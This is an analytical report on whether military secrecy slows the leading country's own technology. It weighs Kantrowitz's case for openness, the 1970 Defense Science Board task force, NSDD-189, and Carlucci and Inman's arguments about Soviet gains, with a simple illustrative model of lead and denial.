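# Does Military Secrecy Slow the Country That Keeps the Secrets?

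## What military secrecy restricts and how to count its cost

Military secrecy is the set of rules by which a government limits who may learn about its weapons, its plans and the research behind them. Governments aim these rules at foreign rivals, but the rules shut out everyone without permission, including nearly all of the country's own people. Suppose a navy laboratory finds a better way to pick out the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea, and classifies the report. Engineers in the rival navy cannot read it, but neither can the university acoustician who would have noticed a mistake in it, or the firm in the next town that is struggling with the same problem. The sailor who will operate the equipment may not hear of it until it arrives on the ship. Whether the country ends up further ahead depends on whether the secret delays the rival more than it delays the country's own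 work.

In this report, the leader is the country that is ahead in a technology, and the follower is the country trying to catch up. The lead is the time the follower needs to match what the leader can do today.

Large-scale scientific secrecy is fairly new in the United States. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on classification at the US Department of Energy, the country had almost no restrictions on the exchange of scientific and technical information before 1940. The armed services held a small amount of secret material, and their radar research in the 1930s may have been their first major classified scientific effort. During World War II, scientists developed radar, the proximity fuse and the atomic bomb in secret, often in university laboratories, and many of them got used to working that way. The federal government funded far more defense research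 after 1945 than before the war, and it classified much of it.

### The kinds of secrecy and whom each keeps out

Classification is a government rule that limits information to people cleared to see it. Presidents set most of the American rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure might reasonably cause. The information is Confidential if disclosure might cause damage, Secret if the damage might be serious, and Top Secret if it might be "exceptionally grave." Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, so the rule mainly affects applied work. It keeps information from rivals, but also from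 everyone in the country without a clearance, including most university researchers and most engineers in private industry.

That order still governed the system in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, reported to the president. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 officials with the authority to classify information in the first place. Anyone who later copies or summarizes the material they classify must carry the markings forward. Agencies also write guides that tell their staff what to classify. The office examined nine of these guides and found eight deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. Sloppy guides can slow a country down by restricting information that no rival would have gained from.

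Under the need-to-know rule, even people with a clearance see only what their jobs require, so secrecy also keeps information from colleagues. Quist describes one way this hurts a laboratory. In open research, news from outside usually arrives through a "technological gatekeeper", a well-connected scientist who keeps up with the field and passes things on in conversation. In classified research, people rely mostly on written reports, and no such gatekeeper is apparent. A scientist may not be free to describe a problem to a colleague in another group of the same organization, even if that colleague has the same clearance and could help.

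Compartmentalization applies need-to-know by dividing a project so that each group knows only its own part. One spy or careless talker can then give away only that part. But few people can see how the parts fit together or notice when two groups are doing the same work.

A special access program goes further by requiring people to be on its own access list as well as hold an ordinary clearance. Under Obama's order, only the president and a handful of senior officials, such as the secretaries of defense and energy, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level will not protect it. The number of people admitted must be "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may limit the oversight office's access to its director alone. A program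 can exclude cleared experts in the same field and the officers who will have to use the result. Stealth aircraft were developed under rules of this kind, so they are a useful test of the effects of such exclusions.

Secrecy orders can bind inventors who never asked to do secret work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Most orders concern inventions made with government involvement, but the Federation noted that the office can also restrict private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that obtains the figures under freedom-of-information law, counted 132 new orders in fiscal year 2017, 39 of them on private inventors.

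The number has risen sharply since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, with 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. Of the new orders, 94 were for classified material and 145 were for export control, so the government can silence an inventor about something that nobody has classified. It renews most orders each year. Under the statute as printed in FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends. At home, secrecy mainly hurts other inventors, who cannot read the patent and so cannot easily build on the invention. The inventor also cannot freely show it to customers or investors.

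Limits on publication can be voluntary or compulsory. In early 1940 a few American physicists voluntarily stopped sending their results on nuclear fission to journals, for fear of helping Germany, but they kept circulating them to other American researchers in the field. This kind of secrecy does about as little harm to the leading country as secrecy can, because the people most likely to use the results still have them. Other limits are compulsory. People who have signed nondisclosure agreements may have to submit their manuscripts for review before they publish, and in 1979, as Quist recounts, a federal court stopped a magazine article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. Agencies also restrict a large class of "controlled unclassified information", which is not formally secret but which law or policy still requires them to safeguard. All these limits keep work from some of its potential readers,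 including reviewers and critics who would have checked it.

### Speed, money and oversight

People who complain about secrecy often have different harms in mind. This report is about how fast the leader's own technology advances. Quist's handbook gives a fairly full list of the ways classification can slow it. Teams repeat work that another team has finished and cannot share. An idea from one field never reaches a neighboring field where it would have solved a problem. Reviewers are few and may lack the right expertise, so errors survive and groups follow dead ends for longer. Good scientists want the respect of their peers, so they avoid work they cannot publish.

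Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, firmly believed in secrecy. Yet he told the Senate in 1946 that keeping scientists ignorant of related work perhaps reduced, in some instances, a man's "ability to do his best work". He thought that military security took priority. He and his critics therefore disagreed mainly about how much secrecy hindered scientists' work, not whether it did.

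The money spent on secrecy is only slightly easier to measure than the speed lost to it. Agencies and their contractors pay for guards, safes, clearance investigations, secure computers and the staff who review old documents. The reported total for government and industry rose from $5.2 billion in fiscal year 2000 to $9.85 billion in 2008 (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). These totals leave out the CIA and the large Pentagon intelligence agencies, whose costs are classified (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Newer figures are less reliable. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal year 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether spending had changed or only the bookkeeping.

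These sums measure money rather than time, but security spending can slow a project with a fixed budget by leaving less for other work. Quist reports an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, but warns that nobody has quantified the indirect costs well. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on, but if the true share were even a fifth, a project with a fixed budget would have a fifth less to spend on engineering.

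Secrecy also weakens democratic oversight, which is a separate harm. In the 1960 US presidential election, the challenger campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against the gap, but the incumbent party's candidate could not use it. This may have seriously harmed voters without slowing any missile program. Weaker oversight does affect speed when secrecy leaves Congress with no independent experts. If the only people who understand a new weapon are the people building it, legislators have little choice but to accept their word that it works, and a bad project can keep occupying engineers who would have been more useful elsewhere.

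### A simple accounting

Quist ends his discussion of scientific progress by telling classifiers to weigh how much they delay an adversary against how much they delay themselves. The accounting below puts that advice into symbols. The simplification is this reference's own, and the numbers are illustrative.

Set the leader's pace under openness at 1, so that it makes one year of progress per year. The follower's pace is f. Secrecy takes a share s of the leader's speed, the own slowdown, and a share d of the follower's speed, the denial. Under openness the lead grows each year by

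1 − f

and under secrecy it grows by

(1 − s) − f × (1 − d), which equals (1 − f) + (f × d − s).

Secrecy therefore makes the lead grow faster only if f × d is greater than s, meaning that the follower loses more speed than the leader. Because the follower is slower to begin with, the same percentage slowdown reduces its speed by less.

If the follower is nearly as fast as the leader (f = 0.9) and secrecy slows the leader by a tenth (s = 0.10), the break-even denial is about 0.11. In this example, the two countries start level and the comparison lasts five years.

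| Policy | Leader's progress (years) | Follower's progress (years) | Lead gained (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Secrecy, d = 0.20 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Secrecy, d = 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.275 | 0.225 |

If secrecy slows the follower by a fifth, the leader gains nearly twice what it would have under openness. If secrecy slows the follower by only a twentieth, the leader gains less than half of what it would have under openness. The leader behaves the same way in both cases and might be unable to tell which one it is in.

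In both cases, the leader's own technology also advances half a year less over the five years. This matters to a government that needs a working weapon by a certain date, such as during a war, but not to one that cares only about the gap.

The last column counts years of work at the leader's open pace. A slower follower needs more calendar time to do that work, about 0.56 years after openness and 1.25 or 0.26 years after the two kinds of secrecy if the denial continues while it catches up. Measured in calendar years, secrecy lengthens the lead whenever d is greater than s. For a follower almost as fast as the leader, this condition is close to the one for years of work, and the three cases rank in the same order.

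The same rule can affect both s and d. Tighter compartments leave fewer people who could betray the whole design, which should raise d, but they also withhold information from more of the leader's own engineers, which raises s. A rule should therefore be judged by how much it raises each. The physicists of 1940 probably did well by this measure, since they withheld their results from Germany but shared them with each other.

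One limit that could change the model's answer is that it treats the follower's pace as independent of the leader's. A follower who copies also slows when the leader slows, because there is less to copy. If the follower made all its progress by copying, a leader that slowed by a tenth would slow the follower by a tenth too. Secrecy with d = 0.05 would then add about 0.65 years of lead and beat openness, although the leader would still make only 4.5 years of progress. Real followers do some research of their own and some copying, so they fall between this case and the model's.

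The other limit works against secrecy, because a leaked secret no longer slows the follower while the restrictions may continue to slow the leader. Under Obama's order, a leak does not by itself declassify anything. Officials who cannot set an earlier date mark information to stay secret for ten years, or up to twenty-five if they judge it sensitive enough. Yet the Defense Science Board (1970), the Pentagon's panel of scientific advisers, endorsed a guess that technical secrets last one to five years. Suppose in the favorable case, with d = 0.20, that the secret leaks after two years and the leader keeps its restrictions for all five. The lead grows by 0.36 years, less than under openness. The secret would have to hold for about 2.8 of the five years to match openness. Even that estimate favors secrecy, because it assumes that the leak only returns the follower to its normal pace and gives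 it no sudden jump.

Official cost figures don't include how much secrecy slows the leader (s) or how much it delays rivals (d), so the dispute is about what we can learn about each from history. For the leader, there are three questions: how much compartments slow the insiders who work on a secret project, how many follow-on inventions domestic inventors fail to make because they never see the first one, and how many faults survive because critics and future users see the design too late. For rivals, the question is how much longer they took than they would have if the leader had kept nothing from them.

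## The case that openness keeps a leader ahead

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr held that secrecy suits a dictatorship, but that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness." Kantrowitz (1989) opens *The Weapon of Openness* with this quotation but doesn't say where Bohr wrote it. According to a scientist who served on a Pentagon panel in 1970, Bohr expressed a similar opinion soon after World War II. On this account, secrecy works for a closed society but much less well for an open one in the long run, and openness removes barriers to rapid development.

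Bohr was mainly concerned with how countries could live with nuclear weapons, and he failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to be more open about them. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College and former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, applied the phrase to a narrower question. He asked whether secrecy helps or hurts a country's military technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

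He accepted that openness also strengthens the adversary, and he used "weapon of openness" to mean its net effect after subtracting the adversary's gains. He thought that secrecy in peacetime slows the leader more than it slows the follower. He did not object to hiding the positions of submarines, and he called secrecy and surprise essential in war.

His broadest evidence is that during the industrial revolution, technology advanced fastest in western Europe and America, which he considered the most open societies of the time. He took Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, as a Soviet admission that the pattern still held. He reasoned that open societies had survived in competition with closed ones, so openness presumably made them stronger. But these societies also had markets, independent courts and good universities, any of which might explain their lead, and they kept plenty of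 military secrets. The comparison gives some reason to think that free discussion in general helps a country's technology, but it is very weak evidence about whether the country would gain by publishing its radar research.

### How secrecy protects errors

Kantrowitz had a better argument, based on the philosopher Karl Popper's description of scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error. People propose ideas, and others find the wrong ones and discard them. Kantrowitz thought secrecy hinders both steps.

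He argued that new ideas rarely gain acceptance inside a hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to convince someone outside it first. Suppose a young engineer at a missile company thinks her chief has chosen the wrong fuel. In an open field, she can publish her calculation, another company can test it, and the chief will hear about it again from a competitor. In a secret project, she can appeal only to the chief and the people who appointed him. An outsider with the same idea may not even know that the project exists.

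Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. A secret project may correct its ordinary errors well enough, but removing a cherished error requires opponents. In open science, opponents can attack the error at meetings and in journals, in front of people whose careers do not depend on whoever made it. In a secret project, the dispute "almost inevitably becomes a political battle", and the side with more political strength wins, however scientific its language.

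The leaders of a large federal program need allies, and this can sway their technical decisions when one option sends money to Ohio and another to Texas. They may also lose part of their budget if they admit to a weakness. Outside critics can push them back toward the technically better choice, but only if the critics can see what they are doing.

The harm should also depend on how ambitious the project is. Engineers who plan a small improvement already know most of what they need, and they can largely follow the plan. A big advance requires research and invention, so its pace depends on how quickly people find new ideas and discard bad ones. On this theory, secrecy does little harm when a country wants slightly better artillery shells but a lot when it attempts something nobody has built. The wartime atomic bomb doesn't fit the theory well, since American scientists built something new,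 in secret, in a few years.

Private companies are also a difficulty for this argument, because they routinely develop products in secret in the countries that Kantrowitz held up as open. He did not discuss this, but he said he distrusted operations that face neither public scrutiny nor "free marketplace control", and a company eventually faces the market. Customers can reject a bad product, while a secret weapon may not face a comparable test until a war. If this explains the difference, secrecy hurts mainly when it delays a test that the project's managers do not control.

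The essay contains little evidence. Kantrowitz wrote that peacetime classified projects have "a very bad record of rejecting imaginative suggestions", but he did not name any rejected suggestions. He also admitted that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias toward openness, because academic scientists earn their rewards by publishing. He thought officials who handle secrets have the opposite bias, because access to deeper secrets gives them status and power. He is probably right about both groups, so their general impressions of secrecy are weaker evidence than the records of particular projects.

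### Whether the damage grows with time

Kantrowitz thought that secrecy corrupts an organization slowly, which would explain the wartime successes. In 1982 President Reagan ordered officials not to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz treated this as a list of the ways people abuse secrecy. When one official successfully hides a failure by classifying it and goes unpunished, colleagues notice and some copy him. As more people do it, the rule becomes harder to enforce and the practice spreads faster.

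A new organization has not had time to develop the habit of using secrecy against its own members. The scientists whom the government recruited at the start of World War II brought their own standards of behavior, and for a while they could keep secrets only from the enemy. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed secrecy system. So he thought secrecy was useful in a short emergency but a bad policy during a long peace.

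A variation on the earlier accounting, again with invented numbers, shows how much it matters whether the slowdown grows. If the follower has f = 0.9 and the denial is 0.20, secrecy adds 0.18 years to the lead each year before subtracting the leader's own slowdown. The slowdown is 0.05 years in the first year and rises by 0.05 each year. Compared with openness, the leader is 0.13 years better off after one year and 0.24 years better off after three. From the fourth year on, the slowdown is larger than the benefit, so the advantage shrinks to 0.03 years after six years, and after seven the leader is 0.14 years worse off than under openness. If the slowdown had stayed at 0.05, the leader would have gained 0.13 years every year for as long as the denial lasted.

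The evidence that the harm of secrecy grows over time is weak. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, has worked in secret for decades, and so have the big defense contractors. They did not obviously do worse work in the 1980s than in the 1950s. A decline could have been hidden, because larger budgets could have made up for worse management and secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing waste. But Kantrowitz needed to show the decline, and he gave no example of a secret organization that got worse as it aged. If the harm is constant, a government might reasonably decide to accept it permanently.

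If he is right about the decline, governments will also tend to maintain secrecy for too long. Its benefits come early and are easy to see, while the harms build up inside organizations that outsiders cannot inspect. A government can announce a secret project that succeeds, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, but it has less reason to declassify the failures.

### Open programs beside the secret ones

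Kantrowitz wanted the government to fund cheap, unclassified academic programs alongside its classified research. These "uncoupled open programs", as he called them, would study some of the same questions, but their researchers would have no access to the secret work. They would therefore have no secrets to give away, and a rival could not infer from their choice of topics what the secret program was doing.

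Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program for defending the country against missiles. An attacker could send many decoys along with the warheads, and the defense would fail if it could not tell them apart. Kantrowitz agreed that the government should carefully guard the design of any particular decoy, since an enemy who knew the design could spot it more easily. But he wanted research into the underlying science to be open. Critics would have a conclusive case if open researchers found countermeasures that the defense could not handle, while success against everything the researchers suggested would give supporters more than assurances to offer the public.

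Kantrowitz thought open research on codes had already shown the value of this. A handful of mathematicians around the world, without access to American secrets, were publishing work on cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, objected that their work would reveal to other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a few open researchers could find what large secret agencies abroad had missed, they could perhaps also find what the American agency had missed. This is the best argument in the essay and a good reason to think that open research helps the leader, though the follower reads the same journals and might gain as much.

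A leader can also share information selectively, with the people most likely to make good use of it, as the American physicists did with their fission results in 1940. That should prevent a good deal of duplicated work without informing the rival. It does less to answer Kantrowitz's point about unexpected ideas, because the leader has to choose the readers in advance and nobody would think to include an unknown young outsider.

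Some of the benefits he expected from open programs have little to do with how soon weapons arrive. He said that because facts at the center of the missile-defense debate were classified, the public could only watch rival authorities contradict each other. He believed openness would strengthen the United States mainly by uniting the country and its allies.

### The Pentagon's task force of 1970

Nineteen years before the essay appeared, a group with much closer ties to weapons work had reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board set up a Task Force on Secrecy in late 1969, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz. One member was Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. He argued publicly against scientific secrecy for much of his career and later championed the highly classified X-ray laser. Other members included William McLean, who had led the development of the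 Sidewinder missile, and Jack Ruina and Robert Sproull, both former directors of the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. The group consulted Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, and the director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. The members' experience inside secret programs makes it hard to dismiss their report as the work of academics who just wanted to publish.

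The Task Force told the secretary of defense that the classification system needed "major surgery". It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for five years on average, but warned against relying on more than one year for vital information. Secrets get out through spying, but also because rivals make the same discoveries independently and American officials and journalists disclose them. At the time, much of the technical information classified Top Secret took twelve years to become fully public. The Task Force wanted officials to set an expiry date when they first classified a document, usually one to five years ahead, and to extend it only on clear evidence.

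The Task Force also thought that the country would benefit from cutting classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent. The proposal was partly meant to improve secrecy, since officials with a tenth as much to protect could think harder about each decision and enforce the rules more strictly. Secrecy would then slow the leader less, and it might even delay rivals more if the remaining secrets were safer.

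Nearly all basic research and most early development would become open. Secrecy would usually begin when a project approached the blueprint stage, with its detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It would ease once the weapon was in service and many people knew about it, though officials would still hide weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The members reasoned that a competent foreign group can rediscover some kinds of technical information fairly easily once it decides to try. Production methods are more like the trade secrets companies keep from each other. Even there, they conceded, secrecy may hold back American users at least as much as a country that is willing to spy.

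They wanted tight limits on releasing high-level war plans, because publishing those would not speed up anyone's engineering. Since this secrecy does not slow the leader's technical progress, even a small benefit can justify it.

The members were especially critical of special access programs, which they thought more likely than not to "seriously impede difficult technical programs". They examined one, called Eighth Card, and concluded that the government should never have made it a special access program. During World War II most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full time on secret projects, so even a tightly restricted project could draw on a variety of talents. By 1970 many of the best had only a loose connection with defense or none, so it was much harder to get that variety from a short access list.

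This explanation of why secrecy did less harm in the war differs from Kantrowitz's. If the Task Force is right, the harm depends on how many good people are inside the system, not on how old the system is, and a government could reduce the harm by admitting more good people.

The classified laboratories were also finding it harder to recruit brilliant people. One member predicted that if the trend continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. That prediction was at least too sweeping, since the United States flew its first stealth aircraft in 1977 under strict secrecy.

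Some members would have gone much further. The Task Force noted that the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country followed, but agreed that this was "not a practical proposal at the present time." Its reasons were political. Existing laws and deeply ingrained attitudes stood in the way, and it thought Congress cared mainly about withholding information from others. It did not conclude that complete openness would be too dangerous, though it expected several kinds of information, such as intelligence sources and operational plans, to stay secret.

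The members based none of these claims on measurement. They gave no calculation for the 90 percent figure, and they supported their claims about American progress with brief mentions of computers, transistors and nuclear reactors. They set aside the financial cost of security and looked closely at only a few cases, explaining that they lacked the time and staff to do more. Their report is best read as testimony from experienced insiders, which is good evidence that secrecy was slowing American work but weak evidence of how much.

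### Open research and guarded designs as federal policy

The Task Force's advice to open the research and guard the designs falls between Bohr's openness and the classification system the Task Force criticized. The US government later adopted part of this advice, but in the early 1980s officials were moving toward more restriction. They worried that the Soviet Union had used American science and technology to build up its forces, and some wanted tighter controls even on scientific papers and face-to-face meetings. The National Academy of Sciences assembled a 19-member panel, sponsored in part by the Defense Department and led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982.

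The panel had to compare the Soviet military's gains from American research with its gains from other sources, such as acquired American equipment. Its members included William Perry, a former head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Samuel Phillips, a former director of the National Security Agency. Intelligence officials gave the panel three secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances heard more. The panel concluded that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the Soviet gains, and it advised leaving most university research unrestricted. Because the panel had access to intelligence on actual transfers, it had better evidence on this point than the Task Force. Outsiders could not check all of that evidence, because part of the panel's work appeared only in a classified version.

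In September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, excluding design, production and similar work whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. Another article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, noted that the government would rely mainly on classification where security required control, and warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

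The directive does less than the Task Force wanted. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it defines fundamental research partly by whether people ordinarily publish the results. So research that the Pentagon already keeps secret falls outside it, even if the science is basic. The directive helps keep open research open but does nothing to shrink the stock of classified work, let alone by 90 percent.

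The directive is still in force, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal article from early 2026. American export rules follow the same idea, so researchers who intend to publish can generally work with foreign colleagues without a license. Universities have long worried that the government would gradually restrict this freedom. University representatives were already seeking a reaffirmation of the directive in 2001, according to COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research*, a handout for a session on export controls.

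The pressure now comes mainly from concern about China. Since 2021 federal agencies have required more disclosure from the researchers they fund and have told universities to set up security programs. In January 2026 the Department of War announced tighter protection for the fundamental research it funds, in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. It later ordered a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations by August 31, 2026, and to end the problematic ones to stay eligible for federal research money.

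Officials still support the principle of openness. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, describes American research as open and more secure than before. It calls for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. It also asks agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps experts out of national security work, which is close to what the Task Force wanted in 1970.

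Many of the new measures restrict who may take part in research or pay for it, but leave the results public. Chinese scientists can still read the published papers, but they miss what they would have learned by working with the Americans who wrote them. The Americans also lose whatever those scientists would have contributed.

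## The case that secrecy buys a lead worth its price

Defenders of secrecy usually argue first that a rival saves time and money whenever it can freely read the leader's results. Some also think secrecy helps the leader's project by keeping people on task and keeping auditors and politicians away. If they are right, secrecy could slow the leader very little, or even speed it up.

### What a rival gains by reading

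Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, argued in a January 1982 letter to the journal *Science* that the Soviet Union took much more from scientific exchanges with the United States than it gave. He was answering William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who had defended the exchanges. Carlucci wrote that the United States sent young students, mostly in the humanities, while the Soviets sent experienced technical people, some of them from closed military institutes. The CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982) reproduces the letter.

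One visitor, S. A. Gubin, came in 1976 to study fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. He worked under a professor who advised the US Navy on such weapons, and he ordered many documents about them from a government information service. He then went home and resumed developing the weapons. The service sold reports on government-sponsored research to anyone at a nominal price, while its Soviet counterpart released nothing outside the country.

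Carlucci also complained that Western papers nearly always name the author's institution and the research sponsor, which Soviet papers often left out. These details can help spies as well as scientists. Admiral Bobby Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviets searched public material very thoroughly to target their espionage better (Inman (1982), in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*).

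The United States provides the clearest example of a country gaining from a rival's publications. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, published a theory that filled gaps in the understanding of how objects scatter radar waves. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) recounts that the US Air Force had the theory translated, and that engineers at the aircraft company Northrop recognized a major breakthrough and used it to design aircraft that radar could hardly detect. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) reports that Ufimtsev's institute also tried applying the theory to aircraft, but the Soviet military showed no interest. Soviet openness helped the United States build a decisive weapon, the kind of loss Carlucci feared. But the theory was worth little to the Soviet Union, which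 did not use it.

Carlucci himself thought that Soviet basic research was excellent on the whole and that the Soviets' weakness was putting technology into production. That is a reason to guard manufacturing methods more than scientific papers, because a physics paper seldom explains how to manufacture anything. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft, said the Soviets could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they did not know how to cut, shape and weld the titanium. On this point Carlucci's evidence supports the 1970 Pentagon task force, which wanted to open the research and guard the designs.

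### How much of the loss came through open science

A Senate subcommittee concluded that the Soviets had used stolen and legally acquired American technology to make "giant strides" in military strength, according to the news story *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*. Even by Inman's account, scientists supplied little of that technology. He told the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence services made about 70 percent of the acquisitions, using both spying and open methods and drawing partly on unclassified reports. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and only a small percentage from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

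Inman had already told two House subcommittees that scientific papers were a "very small part of the problem" (Hilts, in *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*). He still wanted scientists to censor some of them voluntarily. He expected the Soviets to rely more on open sources as the United States stopped more of their spies, so papers could become a larger part of the problem.

Some invented numbers show why the source of the loss matters. Suppose the follower moves at 0.9 of the leader's pace and gets a fifth of its speed from what it acquires from the leader. If scientific papers supply a twentieth of that help, withholding them slows the follower by 1 percent, which adds to the lead only if the policy slows the leader by less than 0.9 percent. If stolen designs supply half of the help, stopping the theft slows the follower by 10 percent, which adds to the lead as long as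 the leader slows by less than 9 percent. Inman's percentages do not show which example is closer to the truth, because he counted acquisitions and not what each was worth, and one stolen guidance system may have been worth more than a thousand papers.

Inman wanted reviewers to consider possible harm to the nation before research began and again before publication, with quick appeals and compensation (Inman (1982), in *Classifying Science*). He pointed out that academics already accept limits on publication from companies that fund their research, and he saw no reason why trade secrets should count for more than national security. This is a fair reply to scientists who object to any restriction on principle, but it doesn't answer the worry that secrecy slows research, since companies' restrictions may slow it too.

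He also said that the government could not publish its reasons for each restriction, because the reasons were often more sensitive than the research. That may well be true, but it means that outsiders have to take on trust how much the restrictions deny other countries. Carey, replying to him in the same magazine, preferred "security by achievement" to "security by concealment" and thought that science would stall if researchers could not freely share half-formed ideas. But he accepted the classification of nuclear weapons research. Though he conceded that it had not stopped other countries from building the weapons, he thought it had served the United States reasonably well.

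### Codes and the secrecy of a project's existence

Inman was especially concerned about cryptography, and his case was stronger there. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) lists the government's fears that open papers might alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes, as Inman had warned, supply codes that the National Security Agency could not break, or help foreigners read American messages. Some American coding machines still in use had been built not long after World War II, so a single paper could shorten the useful life of a great deal of equipment.

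If a foreign government learns that its code is weak, it can replace the code, and the United States loses a source of intelligence. Faster American research would not necessarily bring that source back. Secrecy can therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't help the leading country stay ahead in the underlying science.

Restraint also imposed little burden in this field. Only a few dozen researchers worked in it, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency that reviewed them understood the mathematics. Under a voluntary system set up after 1980, the agency looked at about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two, both of which it resolved with the authors. It still worried that one "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and a low rate of problems does not rule that out. But businesses needed good codes to protect their own data, so too much secrecy could also have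 harmed national security. Inman later thought that he should have worried less. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes a passage from Stanford's alumni magazine in which he said he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

The leading country may also want to hide that a project exists. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, American leaders wanted secrecy partly because Germany might speed up its own bomb program if it learned of theirs. In the accounting, such news would raise the follower's pace (f) without giving it any technical results. Hiding a project's existence harms the people already working on it less than hiding its parts from them, though it keeps out outsiders who might have offered to help.

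### Groves's reasons for compartments

Leslie Groves thought that dividing up knowledge made people work better. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he wrote that each member of the atomic bomb project thoroughly understood his own part, "that, and nothing more." On this reasoning, people who know only their own task will not be distracted by other interesting problems. Groves insisted that his scientists spend all their time on the bomb and give up research with no direct application to it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

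Groves was willing to accept some security risk to finish the bomb sooner. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, although an army counterintelligence officer suspected that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves considered Oppenheimer essential. He later recalled that decisions about clearances had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount." He presumably would not have kept a rule he thought was seriously delaying the bomb, though he could have misjudged the delay.

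Compartments also limit what one spy can steal. Suppose a project has ten groups, each holding a tenth of the design, and each group has a 5 percent chance of containing a spy. If everyone can see everything, the rival has about a 40 percent chance of getting the whole design. If each group sees only its own part, the rival gets about 5 percent of the design on average and will almost never get all of it. The protection is weaker in practice because some people must see how the parts fit together. If one of the ten groups sees the whole design, the rival has a 5 percent chance of getting everything from that group alone.

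Only the protection against spies depends on secrecy. A manager can give a chemist a narrow task and a deadline without hiding the rest of the project from her. Hiding it may make the instruction easier to enforce, but it also keeps her from noticing that someone else needs her result. Groves's argument should be strongest for tasks that managers already know how to divide, such as operating a plant, and weakest when nobody yet knows which problems are related.

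Isolation can also be useful because it keeps teams from copying each other. The Pentagon kept the stealth teams at Lockheed and Northrop strictly apart. Lockheed built the F-117 out of flat panels, while Northrop gave its B-2 bomber smooth curves. Competition and the companies' different backgrounds probably explain much of the difference, but isolation may have helped preserve both approaches.

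However, Westwick describes one exchange between the teams as crucial. Lockheed had considered an all-wing aircraft with no separate body, and officials at the Pentagon's research agency hinted to Northrop that it should consider one too. Northrop eventually used that layout for the B-2. The isolation worked as well as it did partly because a few officials could see both projects and knew when to pass an idea between them.

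### Secrecy as a shield from interference

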